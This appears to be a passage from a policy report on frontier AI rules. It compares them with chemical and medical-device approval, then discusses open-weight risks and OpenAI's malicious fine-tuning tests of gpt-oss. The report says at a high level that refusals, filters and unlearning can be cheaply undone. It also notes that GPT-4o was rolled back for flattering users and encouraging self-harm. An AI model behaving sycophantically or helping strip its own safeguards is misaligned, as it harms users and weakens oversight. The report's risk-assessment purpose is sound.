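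Without that capacity, the state can't check whether a company's chosen tests are any good. Food regulators had this problem even though the Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the inspectors could judge whether a plant followed its plan, but not whether the plan was well designed. The two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

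Singer and colleagues defend California's flexibility on the grounds that acting early could lock in bad rules, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. The law is therefore meant to produce evidence for later rules, but test results that can't be compared would undermine that purpose.

### From voluntary review to approval

Critics with very different politics argue that the US already has a licensing system in practice. Nolan reported in August that Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He predicted that it would be far more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. The missing definitions give some support to the charge of arbitrariness, but outsiders can't judge the burden without knowing the terms.

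The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the same charge in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, based on what officials did in June and July. The government used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market, asked OpenAI two weeks later to limit GPT-5.6, and then reportedly cleared its wider launch. The article, by the same Adam Conner, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. It also quotes Sam Altman saying that OpenAI had been planning an "open access launch" on June 26, which makes it more likely that the government's request delayed the general release by nearly the full 13 days.

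Other critics focused on the lack of criteria. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that even the administration didn't seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable with a broad release. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and blamed it on a failure to prepare and hire experts.

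Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the order creates no licensing system and that courts would quickly block a permit requirement with no statute behind it. That is a good reason to doubt that officials could formally require permits under the order. It is less reassuring about informal pressure, because courts usually have no dispute to decide when a company agrees to a request. The government also has powers outside the order, and it used export controls to restrict Fable 5.

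The withheld records suggest that officials stayed involved after GPT-5.6 launched. According to Bot Mutiny, 28 of them are messages, dated June 25 to September 17, that tell AI companies which trusted partners were cleared to use a covered model before release. Under the order's voluntary process, the government and companies choose these partners together, so the messages don't show that companies needed approval for the releases themselves.

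Coglianese and Lazer's analysis helps explain why an open-ended duty might turn into a requirement for government approval. They argue that when the criteria for a good plan are unclear, a regulator may find it useful to get involved early, even by approving plans in advance. The cost of reviewing many sites often prevents this. Canada required fish processors to get their plans approved, while the FDA, which had less money, checked plans afterward. The criteria for frontier AI are also unclear, but very few companies develop it. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies, so reviewing every new model would be far more practical than approving every fish processor's plan.

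The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks tend to become de facto standards when many companies take part, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure or damage to their reputations.

This outcome isn't inevitable. The FDA let fish processors choose their safety measures without approving their plans in advance, and CAISI apparently completed about 40 evaluations before officials first asked an American company to limit a launch. In California, a company that disagrees about how much testing is enough can release its model and argue later. But the federal government had shown with Fable 5 that it could force a model off the market, and companies had no published standard to cite in their defense.

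A published safe harbor would give developers a standard to meet. If the reported exclusion of open models ended, that standard would be especially valuable to open-weight developers, because they couldn't withdraw released weights to settle a dispute. Without it, their safest course would be to ask officials before release and wait for an answer, which is close to asking for permission.

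## Evidence from new chemicals and medical devices

Rules for frontier AI are too new to show their long-term effects on an industry, but rules for new chemicals and medical devices have existed for decades. From 1979 to 2016, American chemical companies had to notify the government of a new chemical but didn't have to test it first. Congress then began requiring a form of prior approval. Makers of high-risk medical devices have needed the FDA's approval since 1976. The agency has published its criteria for only some kinds of device, which helps researchers estimate how much time clear criteria save.

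### Ninety days' notice without required tests

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. The notice identifies the chemical and describes how the company will make it, how much it expects to produce, how the chemical will be used and how people might be exposed. The company must include any test data it already has, but it doesn't have to run any tests. Until 2016, it could begin production after 90 days unless the EPA had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also required some developers to report safety test results without requiring them to run the tests.

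*Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, cites the EPA's estimate that most notices companies sent about new chemicals contained no test data, and only about 15 percent contained health or safety data. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, puts the share with no test data at 67 percent.

Companies had good reasons not to test. Some tests took more than a year or cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Companies also had to report any danger they found, so they could avoid reporting by not testing. Coglianese and Lazer warned about this problem.

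The EPA tried to fill the gap by comparing each new chemical with similar ones already tested. It screened out most notices this way and gave about 20 percent a full review. By 2005, companies had submitted 32,000 new chemicals, and the reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500 (about 11 percent). Companies withdrew more than 1,600 notices, sometimes after officials said they planned to require tests or restrict the chemical. An EPA official told GAO that companies weren't always sure sales would cover the cost of testing. Testing costs therefore mattered most for chemicals with uncertain markets.

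In 1994, GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* found that under the old system the EPA reviewed new chemicals on time but usually had little or no test data. The information could also go out of date, because a company could later make far more of a chemical or sell it for other uses without sending a new notice, unless the EPA had written a specific rule for that chemical. Fine-tuned models raised the same problem under Biden's order.

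### Europe's required tests

The European Union required companies to submit a "base set" of test results with their notifications. In 1993, the EPA and the EU used those results to check the EPA's predictions. The EPA's methods were good at identifying chemicals that break down slowly in the environment but worse at identifying those that break down readily. In a 2001 study by the manufacturer PPG Industries, the EPA's models predicted very accurately how toxic certain polymers were to rainbow trout but were wrong about the effect on algae in about a quarter of cases.

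The EPA believed its models were more likely to produce a false alarm than to miss a danger, but GAO found them weakest at predicting general effects on human health. The lack of tests also made later reviews harder, because the EPA needed test results from real chemicals to improve its predictions about new ones.

It is harder to tell whether required tests discourage companies from introducing new chemicals. In the United States, which required notice but not tests, companies introduced more than 700 a year on average, so notice alone did not prevent a steady supply. That number doesn't show how many they would have introduced if they had needed to run Europe's tests. Comparing it with the European total wouldn't settle the question, because the two systems had different exemptions and many companies sold in both markets, so the American count could include chemicals tested for Europe.

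### Review times after the 2016 amendments

In 2016, Congress barred companies from making a new chemical until the EPA had formally determined what risk it posed. The agency had previously made such determinations for about 20 percent of submissions and now had to make them for all, but its budget requests for the program stayed roughly level until fiscal year 2023. The table shows review times, using figures from GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023).

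| Period | 90 days or less | 91 to 180 days | 181 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, from June 22 | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| 2017 | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| 2018 | 3% | 8% | 89% |
| 2019 | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| 2020 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| 2021 | 6% | 24% | 71% |
| 2022, to May | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The 2016 figures begin after the law changed, so they are not a baseline for the old rule. The table also leaves out reviews the EPA hadn't finished, which could make the delays look shorter than they were.

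The long reviews rarely ended in refusal. In about 1,200 completed reviews, the EPA prohibited no chemicals outright and blocked 13 until the companies supplied more information. It allowed about 44 percent without restrictions and 55 percent with them. The large share allowed only with restrictions suggests that the reviews were more than a formality.

The need for a formal determination doesn't by itself explain the delays. The EPA must also make one for new microorganisms, and it finished 62 to 97 percent of those reviews within 90 days, depending on the period. One likely reason is the lighter workload, since it completed only 13 to 40 of them per period. The EPA blamed its missed deadlines mainly on a lack of staff and money, while GAO also criticized its workforce planning. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that the new chemicals division had too few staff to finish its reviews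 on time or to write the guidance it was supposed to produce. A shortage of reviewers can therefore leave companies waiting longer and less sure what to submit.

GAO interviewed representatives of 19 manufacturers for *New Chemicals Program* (2025), and 16 reported delays. Eleven said the review process had harmed relations with customers, ten said it had affected them financially and four said it had harmed innovation. These companies don't represent the whole industry, and GAO didn't check all their statements.

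Six of the 19 said the process favored existing chemicals over new ones. About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when reviews began in 1979, and by 2005 the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of them. A slow review can therefore keep a more dangerous old chemical in use. The same could happen with AI if officials held back a model with better safeguards while people kept using an older one.

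The number of notices for new chemicals has fallen. The EPA received 2,623 between the 2016 amendments and November 2024, or about 310 a year, and only 192 in fiscal year 2024. Both rates are well below the average of more than 700 new chemicals a year that GAO reported in 2005. But the fall may have begun before 2016, and companies filed nearly as many exemption requests as notices, so these totals don't show how much the new rule discouraged companies.

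The amendments also required companies to wait when an EPA review runs late. Under the old rule, the EPA lost its chance to act before production began. Executive Order 14409's 30-day window for AI models resembles the old rule, while the process OpenAI went through with GPT-5.6 was closer to the new one.

### The first medical device of its kind

The best evidence on unclear requirements comes from high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers and artificial heart valves. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied 847 of these devices whose makers applied for FDA approval between 1977 and 2007. The FDA sorted them into 249 product codes by design and purpose. Approval took 18 months on average.

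The first device in a product code spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in review than the first follower. Stern counted a device as a follower only if its maker applied after the FDA had approved the first one. The comparison accounted for the year, the medical specialty, the company's experience and whether the device qualified for faster review. Only the first device took significantly longer. Among new drugs, by contrast, each later entrant took about 2 percent longer than the one before. Drugs are more alike than devices, and the FDA has more settled requirements for them.

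By Stern's rough estimate, a 7.2-month delay costs a device about 8 percent of its lifetime revenue.

A first device might take longer to approve because reviewers don't understand the technology, or because nobody yet knows what the application should contain. Stern could separate these explanations because the FDA sometimes gives a new code to familiar technology. For example, it created one for implantable defibrillators with two electrodes in the heart instead of one. Among heart devices, the first in a new code took longer even when the FDA had already approved the same basic technology. Once Stern accounted for the new code, new technology made no measurable difference to approval time.

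An unclear requirement can cause a delay of far more than seven months. Stern recounts that in 2002 Acorn Cardiovascular believed its device for shrinking enlarged hearts was close to approval. But the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost the company $30 million.

### The effect of published guidelines

Between 2008 and 2010, the FDA published guidelines setting out its criteria for four groups of heart devices, including drug-coated stents, which hold arteries open. Stern compared 49 applications from before the guidelines with 15 from afterwards. Average approval times fell by between 2.8 and 6.6 months, depending on the group. When Stern matched the devices with similar ones that had no new guidelines, the estimated fall was 6.1 months, or 41 percent. The later journal article, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), also reports that guidelines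 meaningfully reduced approval times.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The estimate is based on only fifteen applications, and the FDA chose which devices would get guidelines, perhaps favoring those it already understood well. The timing could also exaggerate the effect. Stern ended the main sample with applications from 2007 because the data would have included only the quickest approvals among later ones. The applications made under the new guidelines came after 2007, so some slow ones may be missing.

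Even so, the result supports publishing criteria, whether as guidelines or as a safe harbor. It doesn't support any particular list of tests, because the FDA wrote its guidelines after reviewing several devices of each kind. For example, it had received applications for five drug-coated stents before it published guidelines for them.

### Small firms and lighter rules

Stern also examined whether smaller companies avoid going first. Stern counted a company as financially constrained if it was privately held, had annual revenue of at most $500 million and did not belong to a larger company. Constrained companies made up 7 to 17 percent of those that introduced the first heart device of a kind and 14 to 23 percent of those that followed, depending on how Stern treated companies that larger ones later bought.

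The pattern fits the idea that small companies find it harder to pay for a long and unpredictable review. But the statistical evidence is weak, because none of the three versions of the comparison was significant at the usual 5 percent level, and one wasn't close. Small companies may also have followed others for reasons unrelated to the FDA, such as the cost of developing a new kind of device.

Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* more strongly supports the concern about small firms. Using FDA records, patents and health insurance claims, Rogers found that loosening the rules for medical devices led to more and better new technology, especially from smaller and less experienced companies. Severe adverse events did not increase, and they fell for mature technologies. Rogers's explanation is that product standards and the threat of lawsuits partly replaced review before sale.

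Lighter testing rules can also leave companies and patients worse off overall. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* compares medical devices in the United States with those in the EU, where testing requirements were lighter. Testing delayed new devices and raised costs, but it also helped buyers learn how good the devices were. Using an economic model, the study could not distinguish the US level of testing from the level that would be best for companies and patients combined. Its results suggested that the EU would benefit from more testing. The case for lighter rules is therefore strongest when a technology is mature and other protections work well, and it is hard to argue that frontier AI meets these conditions.

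The evidence that slow reviews reduce innovation is limited, though the complaint is common. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, evidence that delays under the EU's current device rules reduced innovation came largely from companies' own reports until 2026. One of the new studies uses an economic model in which longer reviews use up patent time. It estimates that three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would increase development for the European market by about 13 percent, but nobody has tried the policy.

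### How far the comparison with AI goes

The 7.2 months can't serve as a forecast for AI, because Stern measured extra time under prior approval, where a company has to wait for an answer however long it takes. Under a notice rule with a fixed deadline, unclear requirements would instead lead some developers to do more testing than necessary before they submit a model. The chemicals evidence is closer to the lighter AI rules, and it suggests that companies may instead do hardly any testing. Frontier developers already test much more than chemical companies did, partly because their customers and reputations depend on it, so the 15 percent figure probably overstates the risk of too little testing for the largest of them.

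AI models also go out of date much faster than medical devices. The first device of a kind had the market to itself for an average of 3.8 years, so a 7.2-month delay equaled about 16 percent of that time. Record-setting models on Epoch AI's index have recently come about 53 days apart, so a 30-day delay would last more than half that interval and a 7.2-month delay more than four such intervals. A much shorter delay could therefore harm an AI company commercially as much as the 7.2-month delay harmed a device maker, although the AI company can use its new model for research while it waits.

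Because new AI models replace old ones quickly, however, officials could write useful guidelines much sooner than the FDA did for drug-coated stents. The FDA published its criteria about six years after the first application, whereas at the recent pace of AI development, officials would see five leading models in about nine months. They would also have to revise their guidelines more often.

A bigger difference is that models can be copied freely, which matters most for open-weight models. A chemical company has to make every ton it sells, so the EPA could let it start production and require tests only once output reached a certain level. A closed developer can similarly test further as it admits more users, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't, because it no longer controls the copies. Rogers's finding that protections after sale can replace some review before sale therefore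 applies less well to open-weight models. Delay also does more harm when a model can be copied freely, because everyone who would have built on it has to wait too.

Frontier AI has far fewer developers than the chemical or device industries, so a backlog as large as the EPA's is unlikely, but a small staff could still fall behind. The EPA requested $75.5 million for its chemicals program in fiscal year 2022, about five times CAISI's current budget. It still missed most of its deadlines, though its staff also had to assess chemicals already in use.

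There are so few companies that researchers may never be able to measure the effect on small AI developers as Stern did for device makers. The $500 million limit in that study is also the revenue threshold in California's law, which exempts companies below it from most of its duties. Stern's finding is therefore most relevant to rules without such an exemption, and to new companies preparing their first frontier model. It matters little for Meta or Nvidia, which can easily afford a few months of review.

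## What a test must cover when the weights will be published

A rule that requires every developer to test its models for dangerous abilities before release can mean much more work for one that plans to publish its weights. Unlike a closed developer, which will keep running the model itself, an open-weight developer has to account for changes that other people will make on machines it will never see. It also can't take the model back if the test missed something.

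### Why the same duty means more work

OpenAI could launch GPT-5.6 even though it probably still had undiscovered jailbreaks, because the company would continue to screen requests, close accounts and patch vulnerabilities. An open-weight developer can't rely on these measures after publishing the weights.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month.

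Without monitoring, an attacker also gets more tries. OpenAI staff estimated in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) that gpt-oss-120b would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Someone with a downloaded copy can make all of those attempts unobserved. If a closed service noticed only 1 percent of such attempts and banned the account each time, an attacker would have about a 2.5 percent chance of completing 367 attempts on one account.

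Users can also switch off a model's filters and train it to stop refusing unsafe requests. When Wallace and colleagues retrained their own model this way, it refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its other abilities. One attacker can then publish the altered model for others who lack the skill to make it. Even ordinary fine-tuning sometimes weakens refusals unintentionally.

Later training can also add abilities, and the person adding them may mean no harm. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains an open-weight model for its own work and then publishes the result.

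An open-weight developer has to estimate the most dangerous system that someone else could build from its model. No test can rule out a more dangerous one, so the developer must also decide how much skill, money and time to assume an attacker has.

### Which safeguards still count

Many of the protections that a closed developer can cite in a safety report stop working when the weights are published.

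| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring use and banning accounts | Works | Works only where a hosting service chooses to do it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Work, with gaps | Users can switch them off |
| Fixing or withdrawing the model | Works for everyone at once | Reaches only those who choose to update |
| Staged access | Works for as long as the developer likes | Ends on the day of publication |
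| Training the model to refuse | Works, with gaps | Cheap to undo |
| Removing knowledge after training | Works, with gaps | Usually possible to undo |
| Filtering the training data | Works where the filter is good | Survives best, but not completely |

Filters still have some use, since a developer can publish them with the weights for businesses that want them. Staged access can also help before publication. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI used it to release its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more users got access, including through an API. Z.AI published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

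Casper and colleagues also examined ways to publish only part of a model. A developer could keep some layers on a server, but attackers might be able to reconstruct them, and the constant traffic between user and server slows the model down. A developer could also publish the model in encrypted form, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion.

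### Safeguards inside the weights

The most promising protection is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text useful for making biological weapons. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defenses withstood. The filtered models also did as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

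The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. A more serious limit is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance in a textbook or through a search tool.

OpenAI got a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and cut some biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had the same cut, and found gpt-oss about as good at biology as they would have expected without the cut. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the material is a much weaker treatment than removing it. But it does mean that a developer can't expect credit for filtering its data until someone has tested whether the filter worked.

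In their 2026 review of the research, Casper and colleagues (several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*) conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole area of science, and works poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering can limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. The June 2026 US order on frontier models measures hacking ability, so filtering, the safeguard that best survives publication, may be of little use against the danger the order addresses.

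Defenses added after training have done worse. Their developers often report that a model withstands hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack these defenses, the best hold for only several hundred training steps. Some methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem only to hide it. Tse and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back.

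Even a safeguard that takes thousands of fine-tuning steps to undo may not stop anyone, since Casper and colleagues note that such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training material could be a bigger obstacle than paying for computing, but nobody has established how big. For now, a developer can reasonably claim that good data filtering makes misuse harder in biology, but none of these methods replaces testing the modified model.

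### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

The fullest published example of such testing comes from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in two sizes on August 5, 2025. It was the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025). Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, whereas other developers of open-weight models had mostly measured how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

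OpenAI's staff assumed a strong attacker who had machine learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker themselves, using the company's best training methods. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

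The researchers wanted to know whether the modified model reached "High" capability, a level defined in OpenAI's safety framework, and whether it was more capable than models people could already download. In biology, a model at the High level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They compared the modified model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

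Testing only the released version isn't enough. On a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, human experts scored about 20 percent. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, but after the malicious training it beat the experts.

The modified model did less well at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, staying below expert level even after extra training in that skill. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. The hacking version improved only slightly. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level challenges. No model in the comparison could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided.

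OpenAI concluded that the modified model was below High in both fields and that its release might add a little to the biological abilities of open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other open-weight models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, which strengthens the finding that the marginal risk is small. The finding that the model stayed below High is less certain, because a better-equipped attacker might have used more data or better tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

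The baseline also changed during the work. At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's model. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out and nearly matched gpt-oss in biology, so the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss fell even though the model itself was no safer.

#### What the outside reviewers could check

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on laboratory procedures and a new test whose questions had never been online.

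METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them, but METR's table shows eight. The larger disagreement was over METR's request for clear criteria for deciding that a model had reached High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore read how OpenAI tested the model but can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

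The review was also limited. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days.

#### Two postponements

OpenAI first planned to release its open-weight model in June 2025. Sam Altman postponed it because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'*, so safety testing doesn't explain the first delay. In July, days before the new date, he postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, said "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

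The July plan was to launch the following week, between July 14 and 18 if the launch fell on a working day. The second postponement therefore lasted 18 to 22 days, about as long as the 14 business days OpenAI allowed for changes, although the match may be a coincidence. This delay is one of the few cases where a developer has publicly given both a planned date and a safety reason for missing it.

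No notice or testing rule caused this delay, and the model was probably too small for most such rules to apply. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed, a typical figure, training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is under a third of the EU's threshold and 3 percent of California's.

### What researchers recommend, and what it would cost

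In a 2026 paper, Tse and colleagues propose that before training a model for open-weight release, a developer should estimate how much more dangerous it would be without safeguards. They report that this difference grows with the size of the model. Before release, the developer should simulate a wide range of modifications to the model, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the results with existing models and tools. It should test again after any material change, including a change to the release plan.

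The result puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone. The developer can publish a green model, should restrict a yellow one or release it in stages, and should hold back a red one. Models well behind the best closed models need only light checks, while one that overtook them would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit. Z.AI, which publishes frontier weights itself, helped write these proposals, so they are some evidence of what open-weight developers consider workable.

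Tse and colleagues also want open-weight models to count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability. That makes sense if the developer has measured only the released version. If it has already measured the most dangerous modified version, lowering the threshold partly counts the same danger twice. The developer still can't monitor or recall the model after release, which justifies some extra margin, but perhaps a smaller one.

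In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers describe the attacker they have in mind before they start testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis plan in advance. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, equipment, money and time.

Zhang compared twelve companies' safety policies and found little agreement on which attacker to guard against. The AI company Magic described a hacker with three months, $1 million and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "terrorists", and some described no attacker. Where a rule prescribes no tests, the choice of attacker can decide whether a model passes. The same model can pass if the developer assumes an attacker gives up after 12 tries, but fail if the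 developer assumes 367. Requiring developers to describe the attacker before testing would still let them choose, but not after seeing the scores.

Current practice is far from either proposal. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family was evaluated using all four of the practices the paper recommends, and most were evaluated using none of them. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

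#### Passing is cheap, failing is not

The gpt-oss tests give a rough idea of the cost of testing. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, OpenAI's final training run for gpt-oss-120b would have cost about $4.2 million. Malicious fine-tuning at $1 million, the low end of the attacker's assumed budget, would add almost a quarter to that. At the same price and efficiency, a model trained with 10^26 operations would need about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million, so $1 million would add less than 1 percent. Fine-tuning a larger model costs more, but the test would probably still not be a large part of the total.

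The time needed is also manageable if the model passes. For example, a worst-case test that takes 20 days adds no delay if the developer runs it alongside 35 days of remaining launch work.

A serious problem found in testing can delay an open-weight release much longer than a closed one. Suppose two companies with identical models both find such a problem on day 20. The closed developer builds a new filter in 10 days and still launches on time. The open-weight developer can't rely on a filter. If the problem comes from what the model learned from its training data, the developer may have to train the model again. Casper and colleagues raise this risk because flaws in a training-data filter may only become apparent at the end of a long run. With 100,000 chips, repeating a run of 10^26 operations would take about 29 days. Another 20-day test would follow, and the weights would come out on day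 69, 34 days late. Alternatively, the developer could keep the weights private, add the same filter as its rival and launch through an API on day 35.

A rule that never mentions open weights can still work against them, even if the test it requires is not expensive, when it makes developers look for problems that cost a closed developer less to fix. Whether a developer can afford the risk of finding such a problem depends on its size and money.

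### SB 1047 and duties nobody could perform

California's SB 1047 raised the question of duties that an open-weight developer could not perform at all, rather than tests that are only harder to carry out. The legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

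The bill required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model. Early versions defined this broadly enough to include copies and modified versions in other people's hands. Developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers, so on that reading the bill would have effectively banned publishing covered models' weights. After open-source developers objected, Wiener narrowed the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. An open-weight developer could have met the narrower duty by switching off its own copies, which would have done little to stop the model's use.

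The provisions on derivatives stayed in. A developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor versions others made from it would cause or materially enable disasters such as mass-casualty attacks, and it could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk of this. Someone who fine-tuned the model became responsible for the result as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That amount of computing is about ten times what was used to train gpt-oss-120b, so the original developer would have had to consider very extensive changes by strangers.

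This second duty was demanding but possible to meet. A developer could have tested modified versions, as OpenAI later did, and argued that this was reasonable care. Since the bill set no pass mark, the developer could not have known beforehand whether a court would agree. Newsom gave a different main reason for vetoing the bill, which was that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them.

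The laws now in force contain neither provision. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to have a shutdown capability or to take care to prevent harm from versions made by other people. A large developer would have to test modified models only if its own safety framework promised to do so. Before its law took effect, New York dropped the ban on models that create an unreasonable risk.

If the European Commission ordered a recall, the developer could take down its download page but could not retrieve copies already downloaded. EU rules also require developers to report serious incidents, but an open-weight developer can report only those it hears about. Özcan and colleagues note that, because published models are hard to monitor, the Code of Practice puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users. Fine-tuning a model with less than a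 third of the computing used to train the original usually creates no new provider, so the original developer's risk assessment may be the only one the law requires for most modified versions.

### Whether a stricter test is fair

Supporters of stricter tests for open-weight models argue that a closed developer can correct a missed danger within hours, but an open-weight developer can't correct it in copies that people have already downloaded. They believe that accepting the same evidence from both would favor open weights, because it would credit their developers for safeguards that users can remove. Özcan and colleagues would therefore let developers open their models only as far as they can demonstrate safety.

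The contrast between open and closed models is real but easy to exaggerate. Determined attackers can also get at some of a closed model's dangerous abilities. UK AISI broke the safeguards of leading closed models within hours, and researchers have undone others through fine-tuning services. Publishing weights also lets far more outsiders build defenses and look for flaws, and they may find problems that a pre-release test missed.

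The main counter-argument is that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as the broadly agreed way to judge openness. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, they gain little from a new one, however badly it does in a worst-case test. A long investigation of the new model would then delay its honest users and protect hardly anyone. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it released gpt-oss.

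The argument cannot justify releasing the first open-weight model that is clearly more capable than the others, which is the release where a mistake would matter most. Applying it properly also requires developers to test modified versions of rivals' models, which OpenAI did not attempt. Wallace and colleagues, who had good reason to favor the argument, warn that small increases in risk add up over a series of releases and recommend considering absolute risk too.

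The stronger case is therefore for a stricter test that depends on how the model compares with other downloadable models. An open-weight model about to pass all of them in a dangerous field should face the full worst-case test. The developer of a model that trails them could show this with a comparison that takes days, as long as someone also checks whether the whole group is nearing a dangerous level. A rule could use the same wording for every developer by requiring each to test its model in the most dangerous form its users could give it. For a closed model that users can't fine-tune, that form is a jailbroken one. A closed developer that sells fine-tuning would also have to test what customers could do with it, and an open-weight developer would have to test nearly every change users could make to the model.

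## What compliance costs and which developers pay

Under these rules, a developer pays for testing, staff to write reports, outside testers, lawyers and computer security. It sometimes also loses sales while it waits to release the model. For a frontier model, the direct costs are small compared with the cost of training. How easily a company can afford them depends on its size and whether it charges for the model.

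### Published estimates

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed figures. The nonprofit, which favored binding rules, estimated the cost of complying with a strict European Parliament draft of the AI Act, not the final law. It interviewed people at AI companies and evaluation organizations, and counted only work beyond the safety testing that leading companies already did.

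| Cost per model | 10^24 operations | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €363,000 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| Outside evaluations | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documents and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €981,000 | €1.4 million |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €2 billion |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

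The internal work would take five extra employees three months for the smallest model and more than five months for the largest. The Future Society assumed that outside experts charge $3,000 a day and work ten days a month for one to three months. It also assumed that nine in ten of the largest models would fail their first evaluation and need a second.

The shares look low partly because the investment figures include the purchase of the chips. Renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, and compliance would then add about 1 percent. A company with no testing team would pay more, because the estimate leaves out work that leading companies already do.

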